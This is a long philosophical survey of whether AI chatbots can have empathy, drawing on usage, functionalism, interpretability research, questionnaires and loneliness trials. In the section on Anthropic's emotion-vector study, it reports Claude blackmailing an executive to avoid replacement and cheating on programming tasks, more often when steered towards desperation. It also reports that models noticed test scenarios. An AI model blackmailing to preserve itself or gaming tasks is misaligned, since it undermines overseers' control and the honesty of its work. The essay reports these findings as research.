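Another defence of the definitional claim appeals to how people use words. If enough people use "empathy" for what chatbots do, that is what the word will mean. Rapaport describes how a word for one kind of thing can come to cover a wider class, as "fly" now covers aeroplanes as well as birds. In Turing's 1936 paper, a "computer" was always a person who did calculations, but by 1950 he was distinguishing human computers from digital ones. "Empathy" might likewise come to have a human kind and a machine kind.

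Rapaport also makes a stronger suggestion, that intelligence is "in the eye of the beholding judge". He compares the Turing test to a televised cooking competition, where the winner is whoever the judges prefer, and a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that others would love. He adds that he is not a behaviourist, and that he thinks inner processing is irrelevant only to this kind of verdict.

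Calling a doctor empathic is a claim about him, so a patient who does so is mistaken if he secretly despises her. Agreement among judges therefore doesn't settle who has empathy. It would if empathy were like tastiness, because a diner who enjoyed her soup can't find out later that she didn't, whatever she learns about the cook.

The argument from usage also depends on what people say, and at present that doesn't support calling language models empathic. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, interviewed 21 American chatbot users recruited in the summer of 2025. All had perceived empathy from a chatbot at least once and had used one for therapy or companionship. They should have been the people most ready to call chatbots empathic without qualification.

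Between 16 and 20 of the 21 participants described the chatbot's empathy as a simulation of human empathy. Participants described empathy as understanding, resonating (having matching feelings), caring, expressing and helping. Between 12 and 15 of them thought that resonating and caring marked the main difference between human and AI empathy, but they credited chatbots with the other three components and valued them. One said that a chatbot "can mimic empathy, but it can't actually have empathy for someone else". Another thought that you "fake yourself into believing" in the chatbot's empathy because it is more comforting.

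Interviews with 21 people can't establish how the public uses a word. The interviewers also asked participants to define empathy in general and then AI empathy, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast. In an earlier survey of 300 Americans that Shevlin describes, about two thirds accepted that ChatGPT might have some capacity for experience, so opinion is less settled than the interviews suggest. The interview participants also couldn't see inside the chatbots, so their verdict is no better as evidence about machines than a high rating would be. But it does count against the claim that ordinary speakers already use "empathy" to mean whatever chatbots do.

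The meaning of "empathy" seems to be starting to broaden. One participant said that for a chatbot to have empathy "would be to understand what I'm going through", and to validate it and listen without judging. That is a narrower standard than most of the group applied to people. If speakers drop the qualification "for a chatbot" over the next twenty years, "chatbots are empathic" may become an ordinary and true sentence.

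In 2025, one participant said that a chatbot can't have empathy for someone else. If people later call chatbots empathic only because the meaning of the word has changed, he wasn't mistaken. He used the word in its old sense, just as a clerk who said in 1930 that every computer was a person was right, because "computer" then meant someone who did calculations. But if researchers find that the chatbots of 2025 had something inside them that worked as concern does in people, he was mistaken, even if nobody ever changes how they use the word. Establishing that would require an investigation of the machines, because a survey of speakers could only show how people use the word.

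Block, following Putnam, holds that a whole community can be wrong about what some words apply to. All the people in a village might call a yellow stone gold when it isn't, because "gold" refers to whatever most of the familiar samples have in common underneath. If "empathy" worked like this, everyone could call a model empathic and be wrong. But empathy seems to be several things, so the comparison with gold is safer for a single component, such as concern, than for empathy as a whole.

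### Functionalism

Functionalists agree with behaviourists that it doesn't matter what a being is made of, but they agree with behaviourism's critics that what happens inside it does matter. They define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes in turn. As Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism*, behaviourists link sensory input to dispositions to act, while functionalists also include other mental states among the causes and effects.

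Empathic concern might have roughly this role. It arises when someone notices that another person is in trouble. It directs attention to her situation and produces a desire that things go better for her. That desire combines with beliefs about what would help, competes with other desires and leads to action. If the action fails, the desire leads to another attempt. The friend has a state with this role, although little of it shows in his writing. The actor is driven by a wish to perform well, which ends with the performance. Nothing in Block's robot plays the role, because its table links each history of inputs directly to the next movement.

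The three ways of deciding who is concerned about the woman therefore give different results:

| | By one written reply | By everything it would do | By causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor, who forgets her by Thursday | Concerned | Not concerned | Not concerned |
| The awkward friend | Hardly concerned | Concerned | Concerned |
| Block's robot with a complete table | Concerned | Concerned | Not concerned |

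Dennett's view is closer to functionalism than it first appears. He imagines improving a thermostat step by step, so that it can see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and shop around for fuel. Each new ability requires more complicated machinery, until the thermostat's inner states fit the job of heating that room and hardly any other. Rich and flexible behaviour therefore puts a "severe constraint" on what can be inside the machine that produces it. This helps explain why Block's table seems so artificial, and why long and varied good conduct would be better evidence of what is inside a machine than a good paragraph is.

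A functionalist would look for a state inside the network that responds to a person's need and not just to sad words. It should appear when a man jokes that he has stopped taking his heart tablets, and be weaker or different when a novelist asks for help with a funeral scene. It should affect not only the reply's tone but also what the model advises, what it checks and whether it interrupts another task to raise the matter. Researchers could then weaken the state. If the model stopped warning people about their tablets but its condolences stayed as warm, the state would have been serving part of the function of concern, and something else would have produced the warmth.

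A state that tracked only what the reader wants to hear could pass many of these tests, because people usually like being helped. Only the cases where pleasing someone and helping them require different replies are informative.

Affective empathy is a harder condition to meet. When the friend shares the woman's sadness, he is in a state like the one he would be in if his own father had died. To share a feeling this way, a model would need states that play the role of sadness when things go badly for it, and another person's trouble would have to be able to cause those states. A functionalist therefore has to ask whether things can go badly for the model before asking whether it feels bad for anyone else.

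Functionalists also have to decide how detailed the role should be. If the role of grief includes a tight throat and a loss of appetite, no computer program can grieve, and neither can Block's Martians if their bodies work differently. If the role of concern includes little more than hearing bad news and saying something kind, the actor again counts as concerned. A sensible description lies somewhere in between, but functionalism alone doesn't determine where, and people who disagree about whether a model is empathic may be disagreeing about how detailed the role should be.

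Even a good description may leave something out. Block imagined giving everyone in China a two-way radio and having each person imitate one nerve cell, so that together they reproduced the workings of a single brain. If they reproduced the friend's brain on the night he lay awake, the country as a whole would have a state with the same causal role as his concern. A consistent functionalist has to say that this system of people and radios was worried about the bereaved woman, even if none of the people had heard of her. Most people who find that absurd think the system as a whole would feel nothing.

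## Does empathy require feeling, and do the models have anything like it?

Affective empathy requires feeling by definition, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the rest of empathy does too. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that empathy depends on an emotional response that no AI can have. It concludes that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both", however much engineers improve it. The paper confines this argument to medical and nursing care and accepts that AI may become very good at cognitive empathy.

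### Feeling as a guide to attention

Montemayor and colleagues argue that a doctor empathises by imagining what a particular moment is like for the patient, guided by her own emotional response. If a patient says anxiously, "my headache just kept coming back", a doctor who grows uneasy along with him notices that the headache matters to him and asks about it. They call this shared feeling resonance. They cite studies in which patients first dropped emotional hints and revealed more only when they sensed that the doctor was responding.

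Their argument has four steps:

1. To empathise is to imagine how a situation feels to the person in it, guided by resonance with that person's emotions.
2. Resonance comes from our biology, and rules about cases can't replace it.
3. An AI system can only represent a patient's situation and draw inferences about it.
4. Therefore an AI system can't empathise, even if it gives the same answers as someone who does.

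To support the second step, they borrow a point from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a man doesn't discover he is sad by noticing that his head is hanging. From this, they argue that he doesn't discover a friend is sad by matching her expression to one of his own and inferring that she must feel the same, but is affected by her sadness before he infers anything.

The third step is the weakest. The paper appeared before ChatGPT, and it describes a system that applies rules to a patient's data. That description fits ELIZA better than a network whose developers never wrote rules for consoling people. Such a network may respond to an anxious phrase as automatically as a doctor does, so we can't distinguish machines from people just by saying that machines infer and people respond. Responding automatically wouldn't make the network's response emotional, though.

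Montemayor and colleagues also consider the objection that "empathy*", which produces the same results as empathy without any feeling, would be enough. They answer that AI has no intention to help, so it could help a patient only by accident. This goes too far, because a smoke alarm doesn't intend to help anyone, yet it doesn't go off in a fire by accident. The alarm does lack a motive, so their answer is better understood as a claim that AI has no empathic concern.

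They then concede that the person who empathises "needs no qualitative states", meaning no experiences with a felt quality. The doctor should be attending to the patient, and attending to her own feelings can get in the way. If so, a machine's lack of consciousness wouldn't be enough to disqualify it. To be disqualified, it would also have to lack a kind of attention that is triggered by another person's emotion and aims at helping. Researchers could look for that kind of attention inside a machine, so it seems hard to rule out in principle.

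### Misselhorn's three conditions

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, writing in The Conversation in March 2024, argues that genuine empathy requires experience. Her first condition is congruence, which means that the empathiser must feel what it is like to have the other person's emotion in that situation. The second is asymmetry, which means that the empathiser has the emotion only because the other person has it, and that it fits the other person's situation better than the empathiser's own. The third is other-awareness, at least a rudimentary sense that the feeling is about someone else.

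The friend who hurts for the bereaved woman meets all three conditions. The woman's brother may not, although he grieves as much as she does, because he has lost the same father and would be grieving anyway. A toddler who cries because another toddler is crying fails the third condition, since he has caught the feeling from the other child.

Misselhorn argues that artificial systems don't know what it is like to feel anything, so they fail the first condition and we needn't consider the other two. Her conclusion follows from her definition and her premise about machines. But she has defined something close to affective empathy, and by her standard the nurse who cares about her cancer patients without sharing their fear has no genuine empathy for them. Someone who finds that too strict can still agree that machines feel nothing, but would conclude only that they lack one component of empathy.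 Her premise about machines is plausible, but she doesn't argue for it.

### The comparison with psychopaths

Montemayor and colleagues write that psychopathic patients are very good at cognitive empathy but completely lack the remorse associated with emotional empathy. They ask whether a machine with the same combination would be "psychopathic". Misselhorn also makes the comparison, because a machine can recognise emotions, imitate empathy and manipulate people with it. She adds that designers choose a machine's purposes, whereas psychopaths choose their own.

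The comparison is a useful warning that understanding people isn't the same as wishing them well, but it doesn't show that feeling is what's missing. A swindler who felt his victim's fear but still didn't care about her would be no safer for her, and might even enjoy the feeling. The nurse is safe for her patients even though she doesn't share their fear. Cognitive empathy is dangerous when someone lacks concern for others and has a use for what he learns about them.

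Misselhorn's contrast between psychopaths and machines is also weaker than it looked in 2024, because the designers who train a model don't choose everything it then does. In an Anthropic test described below, a version of Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, although nobody had told it to.

### What the recipient can sense

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), Perry grants that AI can learn to say the right thing. But she argues that knowing a machine wrote it "demolishes any potential for sensing" that someone genuinely shares your pain or joy. She seems to assume that people value empathy partly because they sense that another person shares their feeling, and that they can't sense this in something they believe feels nothing.

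This may explain why labels lower ratings, but the conclusion is about recipients. If the bereaved woman wrongly believed that her friend had used a chatbot, she would lose the same sense of company, even if he had wept as he wrote. To show that machines don't share feelings, Perry needs a further premise, which she gives in Nautilus' *Your Chatbot “Friend” Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025). She holds that sharing joy or pain comes from real-life experience, so a chatbot that claims to share yours is "just faking it". *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* similarly calls such claims untruthful, however eloquent they are. A model can avoid making them by writing only about the woman, as in "You never got to tell him", instead of saying "I feel your pain".

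Tagesson and Stenseke's objection to her argument from cost applies here too, because a recipient's attitude doesn't settle whether someone empathises with them. They also cite research in which people credited animals with less of a mind than their own standards justified. Attitudes to animals can change, and Tagesson and Stenseke think attitudes to AI can too. But a change of attitude matters only if it follows the evidence. People who come to think pigs suffer can point to the pigs' nervous systems, and a believer in empathic AI would need comparable evidence.

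Their other reply is that today's systems respond with the same generic empathy to everyone, so they are the wrong measure of what is possible. This is a fair answer to anyone who says AI could never be empathic. It is a weaker answer to Montemayor and colleagues, whose argument doesn't depend on how advanced the system is. Tagesson and Stenseke accept that affective empathy may be impossible for AI, and say that obstacles in principle would be a better reason to deny it empathy than people's attitudes, which can change.

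### What a machine would need in order to feel

*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) describes one way to try to build a machine that feels. It starts from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's view that feelings express flourishing or distress in both body and mind. A newborn cries when hunger or cold threatens its body's balance. A robot with a low battery or an overheating motor is in a somewhat similar position.

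A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, but few people think it feels bad. Lim and Yalçin therefore suggest adding a hub modelled on the insula, a brain region that monitors the state of the body. The hub would register each kind of trouble as negative and adjust the robot's behaviour, for example by slowing it down to save power. They accept that programming these reactions in advance would not be enough, and think the robot would also have to learn what its states mean by interacting with people, as infants do. In 2015, Lim and a colleague built a basic version, which human caregivers praised, scolded and comforted.

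Nobody knows whether a more complete version would feel anything. But the proposal makes it clearer what a chatbot lacks. A chatbot has no body to keep in balance, so it isn't obvious what could be bad for it the way an empty stomach is bad for a baby. Lim and Yalçin also doubt whether anyone should build such a robot. If it could feel pain, its makers would be inflicting pain on it, and it might learn to get rid of whatever causes its pain, including people.

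### Empathy without shared feeling

*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. AI systems can plausibly meet that definition, and requiring them to feel something too holds them to a stricter standard. Others in health care object that simulations copy the outward signs of empathy without its "moral footing", as *Why care resists coding* puts it.

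According to *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024), the requirements depend on the job. In psychotherapy or the long-term treatment of a chronic illness, patients must feel that someone truly cares for them. By one account it cites, they must perceive that the carer wants to help because their well-being matters in itself. So it may be reasonable to ask more of a therapist than of someone answering a question about a rash.

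The Association for Psychological Science suggests asking which aspects of empathy AI can reproduce instead of whether it is empathic. Cognitive empathy is the easiest to attribute to a model. Whether a model could also have the emotional and motivational components depends on whether it has states that function as feelings or motives, and researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out.

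### Emotion concepts inside Claude

The most detailed attempt so far comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that Anthropic has since replaced. As the network processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers wanted to know whether particular patterns in these activations stood for particular emotions.

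They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each one they had Claude write twelve stories on each of 100 topics, which makes about 205,000 stories in all. Claude had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought, without using the word or its synonyms. The researchers then averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

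vector for an emotion = average for its stories − average across all emotions.

Finally, they removed patterns that were also common in unemotional dialogues. This left a direction in the space of activations, and the researchers can measure how far the network's activity points in that direction at any moment.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that she felt really great, had just taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) and wanted help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, activity along the "terrified" vector rose sharply just before Claude's reply. The user was cheerful in both versions, so the activity reflected the danger she was in, which is part of what a functionalist would look for in concern.

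Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering, which means adding them to the network's activity or subtracting them while Claude was working. In one scenario, Claude played an office assistant that learned from company emails that a new system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Steering it towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it to zero. The researchers used an early version of the model because the finished one too often noticed that the scenario was a test.

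They found a similar effect when they gave Claude programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the strongest steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with the strongest steering towards it. Something in the network that represents desperation makes the model act more as a desperate person might, which counts against the idea that its emotional language is only decoration.

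### Whose emotion is it?

To answer a frightened user calmly, Claude's network needs to represent the user's fear separately from the calm of the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it does keep such emotions separate. They took eight messages to which Claude should not simply respond in kind, compared activity at the end of each message with activity just before Claude's reply, and found a correlation of only 0.11. Activity along the "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight cases, even when the user had just called Claude's last response useless.

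The researchers also had a model write conversations in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion, and extracted separate vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and the emotion of the other party. The two sets were nearly at right angles, so activity along one barely predicts activity along the other. But neither set was specific to Claude or to the user, since the same vectors represented the emotions of both, and of two invented people talking to each other. A novelist similarly uses one idea of fear for all her characters, including one who shares her name. Human beings normally have emotions from a single point of view, but the study found nothing in Claude that marked one set of emotions as its own.

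Affective empathy would require the other party's emotion to produce a similar one in the model. The researchers tested for a link by giving Claude a plain greeting and steering it with vectors for the other party's emotion. Claude wrote "You're safe" when that emotion was fear and apologised when it was anger, but other replies made little sense.

They then checked which of the speaker's emotions were closest to each emotion in the other party. Fear in the other party was closest to "valiant" in the speaker, but "afraid" was also among the closest, which may be a trace of emotional contagion. Nervousness was closest to "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated", which are unsympathetic reactions.

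Across all the emotions, unpleasant ones in the other party had almost no correlation with unpleasant ones in the speaker (0.07), and intense emotions in one tended to accompany milder ones in the other (−0.47). That looks more like steadying a conversation than sharing a feeling. This evidence is indirect because it compares only the directions of vectors, and the invented conversations may have shaped the result. But if Claude shared people's feelings in any general way, we might have expected more sign of it here.

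### Warmth or concern?

One experiment suggests that the "loving" vector is not the best candidate for empathic concern. A user wrote that her paintings predicted the future and that she was now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude explained how people notice coincidences and forget misses, proposed a dated test of her predictions and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. After strong steering towards "loving", Claude stopped doubting the predictions and told her to paint "with intention" instead of fearing her gift. Steering away from "loving" made Claude blunter, and it still rejected her belief.

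Someone who cared about this woman would be unlikely to encourage a belief that was frightening her. The vector seems to have controlled how warm Claude sounded, at the expense of helping her. That makes it closer to expressed empathy than to concern, and is a reason not to read too much into the vectors' names. The researchers derived the vectors from stories about loving characters, which can be sentimental.

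There is slightly better evidence of something like a motive. The researchers ranked 64 activities by asking Claude to choose between pairs of them. Comforting someone who is struggling came sixth, far above putting data into tables. Activities that Claude ranked higher also tended to activate the "blissful" vector more strongly, and adding that vector raised an activity's ranking. So Claude has a fairly stable preference for comforting people, and its emotion concepts influence such preferences. But these choices were hypothetical, and Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful. An experiment in which comforting someone conflicted with another of Claude's goals would better show how strong the preference is.

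### What Anthropic's researchers don't claim

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of emotional human beings and driven by abstract representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they leave open whether a machine could. They also stress that Claude, unlike a human, has no heartbeat or hormones. And while a person who has had terrible news stays sad when reading a cheerful sentence, Claude's representations mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words.

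The researchers searched for a lasting emotional state and did not find a convincing one. They trained a detector that did well on their own invented dialogues, but on ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content. Claude can still look back at earlier parts of a conversation and return to the same emotion, so it may seem sad throughout without any continuous sadness. The researchers don't know whether this difference matters. It probably does for affective empathy, since we expect a friend's sadness to last beyond the sentence in which he expresses it.

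### How emotions work in living things

The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross think that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), they argue that emotions have two functions in living things, one of which is to interpret situations. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, depending on what it means to them. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does something partly similar when it picks up the emotional significance of a conversation.

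They are less impressed that the researchers found a consistent vector for each emotion, because brain imaging has not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. Fear, for example, looks different in different people and on different occasions. They therefore suspect that the researchers found Claude's concept of fear and not a state of fear. They may be right, but the consistency is weak evidence for this, because the researchers made each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, and an average is a single direction however much the individual cases vary.

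The second function is to reorganise how a creature thinks and acts. When you are afraid, your attention narrows, you decide faster and your body gets ready to move, and this lasts until the danger passes. They regard these changes as part of the fear itself. They argue that nothing comparable happens in Claude, because the network goes through the same fixed sequence of computations for each token, whatever emotion is active. An emotion vector influences the next word just as any other feature of the conversation does.

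This is their better objection, but the steering results keep it from being decisive. Steering Claude towards "desperate" changed which strategies it considered and how far it would go, which resembles a shift in motivation. The study didn't establish whether desperation also narrows what the network attends to, or how long such changes last without steering, though researchers could measure both.

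Goldenberg and Gross say that evidence of this kind would persuade them that a model has emotions, if it showed that emotion-like states reorganised the model's processing in a sustained way. They don't require a body, a facial expression or even conscious feeling. They point out that a group under threat can show collective fear, with its members attending to the danger and deciding more quickly, although the group has no body of its own. The Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, is more cautious about comparing brains and models. Its *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

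A model that met this standard would have emotions, but not necessarily empathy. Fear of being replaced is fear for oneself, and Claude's vectors showed little sign of fear or sadness for someone else.

### Giving models the questionnaires

It would be simpler to ask the models. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave standard psychological tests to eleven language models between June and November 2024 and compared the results with published scores for people. Three of the tests measure cognitive empathy. The Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people describe themselves, was their measure of affective empathy. These are the results for the three strongest models:

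| Test | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining bluffs, white lies and misunderstandings in stories (out of 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 (eight-year-olds) |
| Choosing what someone would feel in a situation | 80% | 71% | 73% | 71% (psychology students) |
| Naming emotions from pictures of eyes | 83% | 47% | 40% | 67% (master's students) |
| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire (out of 64) | 14 | 12 | 12.5 | about 44.5 (psychology students) |

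Williams and Rosman conclude that large models consistently outperform people at cognitive empathy and fall well short of them at affective empathy. The first conclusion is too strong for these results. The people who did worse on the stories were children, and only GPT-4o clearly beat the students at judging what someone would feel. It also scored highest on the eyes test, but not significantly higher than the students. Still, the text-based results are good evidence that by 2024 the best models could work out what people in short written scenarios thought and felt. These tests have correct answers, so a model can't pass them just by sounding kind.

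The low scores on the last test are harder to interpret. The questionnaire has sixteen statements, each scored from 0 to 4 according to how often it applies. Half of them describe a lack of empathy, such as "I become irritated when someone cries", and the usual scoring reverses these, so "never" scores 4. A machine that feels nothing and truthfully answers "never" to every statement should therefore score 8 × 4 = 32. Five of the smaller models and Microsoft's Copilot scored between 0 and 1. With the usual scoring, that would mean answering that the statements describing a lack of empathy, including the one about crying, apply always or almost always.

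Williams and Rosman describe the score as the sum of the answers. If they added up the answers without reversing the scoring on half of them, answering "never" throughout would give a score of zero. They may also have counted refusals as zero. Either way, the scores probably reflect models denying that they have feelings more than any coldness towards people. The questionnaire also covers more than shared feeling, since one statement is about a strong urge to help someone who is upset.

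### Why a model's word is weak evidence

Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-report is a doubtful measure of affective empathy even in people. But a person who says that her friend's news upset her usually says so partly because it did. A language model may say the same thing only because it is imitating people, and developers also shape how it talks about itself. It could learn to claim or deny feelings whether or not it has them, so its self-reports tell us little about whether it does.

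Training can greatly change such answers. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop offering it. Before its later training, the model wrote that it had no personal desires or fears about its own existence. The finished model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". Training had also increased activity along the "brooding" vector, so the new answer matched a change inside the network. But the developers' training produced both, and we still can't tell from either whether Claude feels unsettled.

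A model's words also don't always reveal what is influencing it. In one of the programming tasks, steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat every time, yet its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. When the researchers steered Claude and had it complete the sentence "I feel", the matching emotion became more likely, but so did other emotions. When steered towards "sad", for example, it wrote about the difficulty of answering truthfully.

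A model's self-reports would be more useful if they reliably matched changes that researchers had made inside it without disclosing them. If a model could report when researchers had strengthened its "sad" vector, its reports would reflect a real internal state. We would still not know whether that state was a feeling, or whether another person's grief could ever cause it.

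## If people are helped, does it matter whether the empathy is real?

Whether the empathy is real matters a great deal for what we should call these systems, and less for whether people may use them. Good effects on people can be a reason to use a system without being a reason to call it empathic, although the practical claim is that they justify both. A hot-water bottle comforts people, which is a good reason to bring one to somebody in pain but not a reason to call it affectionate.

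### The argument from benefit

Inzlicht and Cameron made the case for using such systems in a 2024 paper, *In praise of empathic AI*, written with the philosopher Jason D'Cruz and the psychologist Paul Bloom. The four had disagreed about the nature of empathy and whether to be for or against it, but they agree that expressions of empathy can leave people feeling understood and cared for. They argue that if AI helps more people feel this way, it could increase human flourishing.

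They think AI might be especially good at this because it seems to lack some human failings. People tend to avoid empathising with strangers, tire of empathising, favour members of their own group, and break rules of fairness for someone they feel for. When the four tried prompts inspired by classic psychology experiments, ChatGPT did none of these things. But this was an informal test of one early chatbot, so it shows little about how evenly a model treats people across thousands of conversations. The point about tiredness is safer, since a program can answer as readily at any hour.

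They conclude only that researchers should investigate how to design such systems to do good. They set aside whether a model can have empathy, and their argument doesn't bear on that question because all the benefits are to the recipient. If the bereaved woman sleeps better after talking to a chatbot, we haven't learned whether the chatbot cares about her. The argument can support using the chatbot, but only if people like her do end up better off.

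### Do people end up better off?

Researchers have begun to measure how people feel after receiving support, because high ratings don't establish that it helped them. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (July 2026) described five studies with 1,233 participants. Researchers there and at Durham University compared messages from people with messages from three 2024 models, ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The messages responded to everyday troubles, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. When the trouble involved anger or fear, the models' messages seemed more supportive than people's and left participants calmer or happier. When it involved sadness, both kinds of message worked equally well.

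The researchers also looked for the reason for the models' advantage. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, an earlier version of the research, describes an experiment with 196 people in which emotional validation, such as telling someone that their sadness is understandable, didn't explain it. In another experiment, with 188 people, the advantage came from "actionable support", meaning specific things to do, such as a breathing exercise or a step-by-step way to rethink the problem. Such suggestions helped whether they came from a person or a model.

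This finding is a problem for the view that the models are empathic because they help. Choosing a suitable exercise may take some understanding of the person, but the same exercise printed in a leaflet could probably do some good too. The finding also fits poorly with the scoring rules in Kumar and colleagues' coaching experiment, which deducted points for unsolicited advice, so a reply can apparently score lower on empathy because of the part that helps.

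Loneliness is a harder test, because relief has to last. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend* describes the results of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). People felt significantly less lonely after fifteen minutes with a friendly, empathetic bot, and the improvement was about the same as after talking to another person. A bot told to be helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a useless one had none, so empathic wording seemed to add something. Participants who talked to the friendly bot every day for a week also felt less lonely.

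Two longer experiments were less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the first, which followed 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot named Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and Sam did no better than the journal. The comparison was not quite even. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had briefly met face to face, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

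The second study is much larger. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that many of the 12,365 participants found the conversations pleasant. Yet the group that had them became lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

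With about 6,000 people in each half, this experiment could usually detect an average difference as small as a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the harm may be real but small for most people. The participants were also following instructions, and people who choose to talk to a chatbot may fare better. But the result shows that people can enjoy these conversations while their lives get a little worse, and no rating of the conversations would reveal this.

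Flourish, an app built for a narrower purpose, did better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the app improved users' mood and sense of belonging and reduced their loneliness. Flourish aims to build on people's strengths with research-based methods, so these results don't show whether an ordinary chatbot would have the same effects.

### Compared with what?

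A chatbot may help one person and harm another because it replaces different things in their lives. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that we should always judge the effects of using AI against whatever it replaces. For example, suppose an evening with a chatbot makes a man 2 points less lonely than an evening alone, and an evening with his sister makes him 5 points less lonely. The chatbot gains him 2 points whenever he would have been alone and costs him 3 whenever he would have seen her. If it replaces her on a proportion *f* of the evenings, he breaks even when

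2(1 − *f*) = 3*f*,

which gives *f* = 0.4. He is better off if the chatbot replaces his sister on fewer than two evenings in five, and worse off if it replaces her more often. These numbers are invented, but they show how an experiment on a single evening could find a benefit and an experiment lasting a month could find harm. The French participants' solitary meals suggest that some of them did see less of other people because of the conversations.

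People's preferences can also shift as they use a chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. In a separate study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

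*In praise of empathic AI* had similarly warned that people who get used to tireless empathy may come to think less of the limited empathy their friends can offer. They may also lose practice in empathising, as drivers who rely on satellite navigation may forget how to find their way. Shi and colleagues' results are consistent with the first worry, though preferring to talk to an AI rather than a stranger needn't affect how someone treats a friend.

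### Is feeling calmer always a benefit?

Most of these studies count it as a success when an unpleasant feeling fades. Curry and Cercas Curry attacked this assumption in *Computer says "No"* in December 2022. They argue that emotions inform us and move us to act. Grief can show a man and his family how much he valued what he has lost. A woman who is the best candidate for a promotion but is refused it because of her gender may be angry enough to write a letter of complaint. They call a chatbot that soothes her anger simply because it is unpleasant "an emotional pacifier".

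They add that an emotion can go wrong in several ways. It may not fit the situation, as when someone fears a harmless spider. It may fit but rest on bad reasons, as when someone fears tsunamis because he thinks they cause genetic mutations. Anger at a gunman may be fitting and reasonable but unwise to show. Pleasure in someone else's pain may be morally objectionable. To know whether to calm someone or encourage her, a friend must judge all this and consider what she is like. If she rarely stands up for herself, the friend may try to make her angrier.

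Curry and Cercas Curry conclude that conversational AI should not try to regulate emotions, because it can't understand them well enough to judge them and nobody can hold it responsible for mistakes. The first reason is much weaker now. By 2024, the best models did well on tests of what people in short scenarios would feel, and a model can ask why someone was denied a promotion. The second reason is an argument against leaving a machine unsupervised, but a company can be responsible for what its product does.

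Refusing to respond to emotion can also do harm. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* notes that even an AI that listens in an emotionally neutral way can make its users feel insignificant. Curry and Cercas Curry's argument is more useful as a caution about the evidence. The Manchester researchers found that models were especially good at easing anger, and one of their examples was a missed promotion. Whether the employee is better off calmer depends on why she was passed over, which measuring her mood can't reveal.

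### Contact with reality

Suppose a chatbot improved the bereaved woman's life by every measure a psychologist might use. Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?*, appeal to the value of being in contact with reality, which such measures leave out. Ten people signed the paper, including Perry and all three philosophers and physicians who had earlier argued that empathic AI is impossible in principle.

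The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic argument for this value in 1974. He imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or being loved, and make you forget you were in a machine. Many people would refuse to plug in for life. If they are right to refuse, we want to actually write the novel and be loved, not just to feel as if these things had happened.

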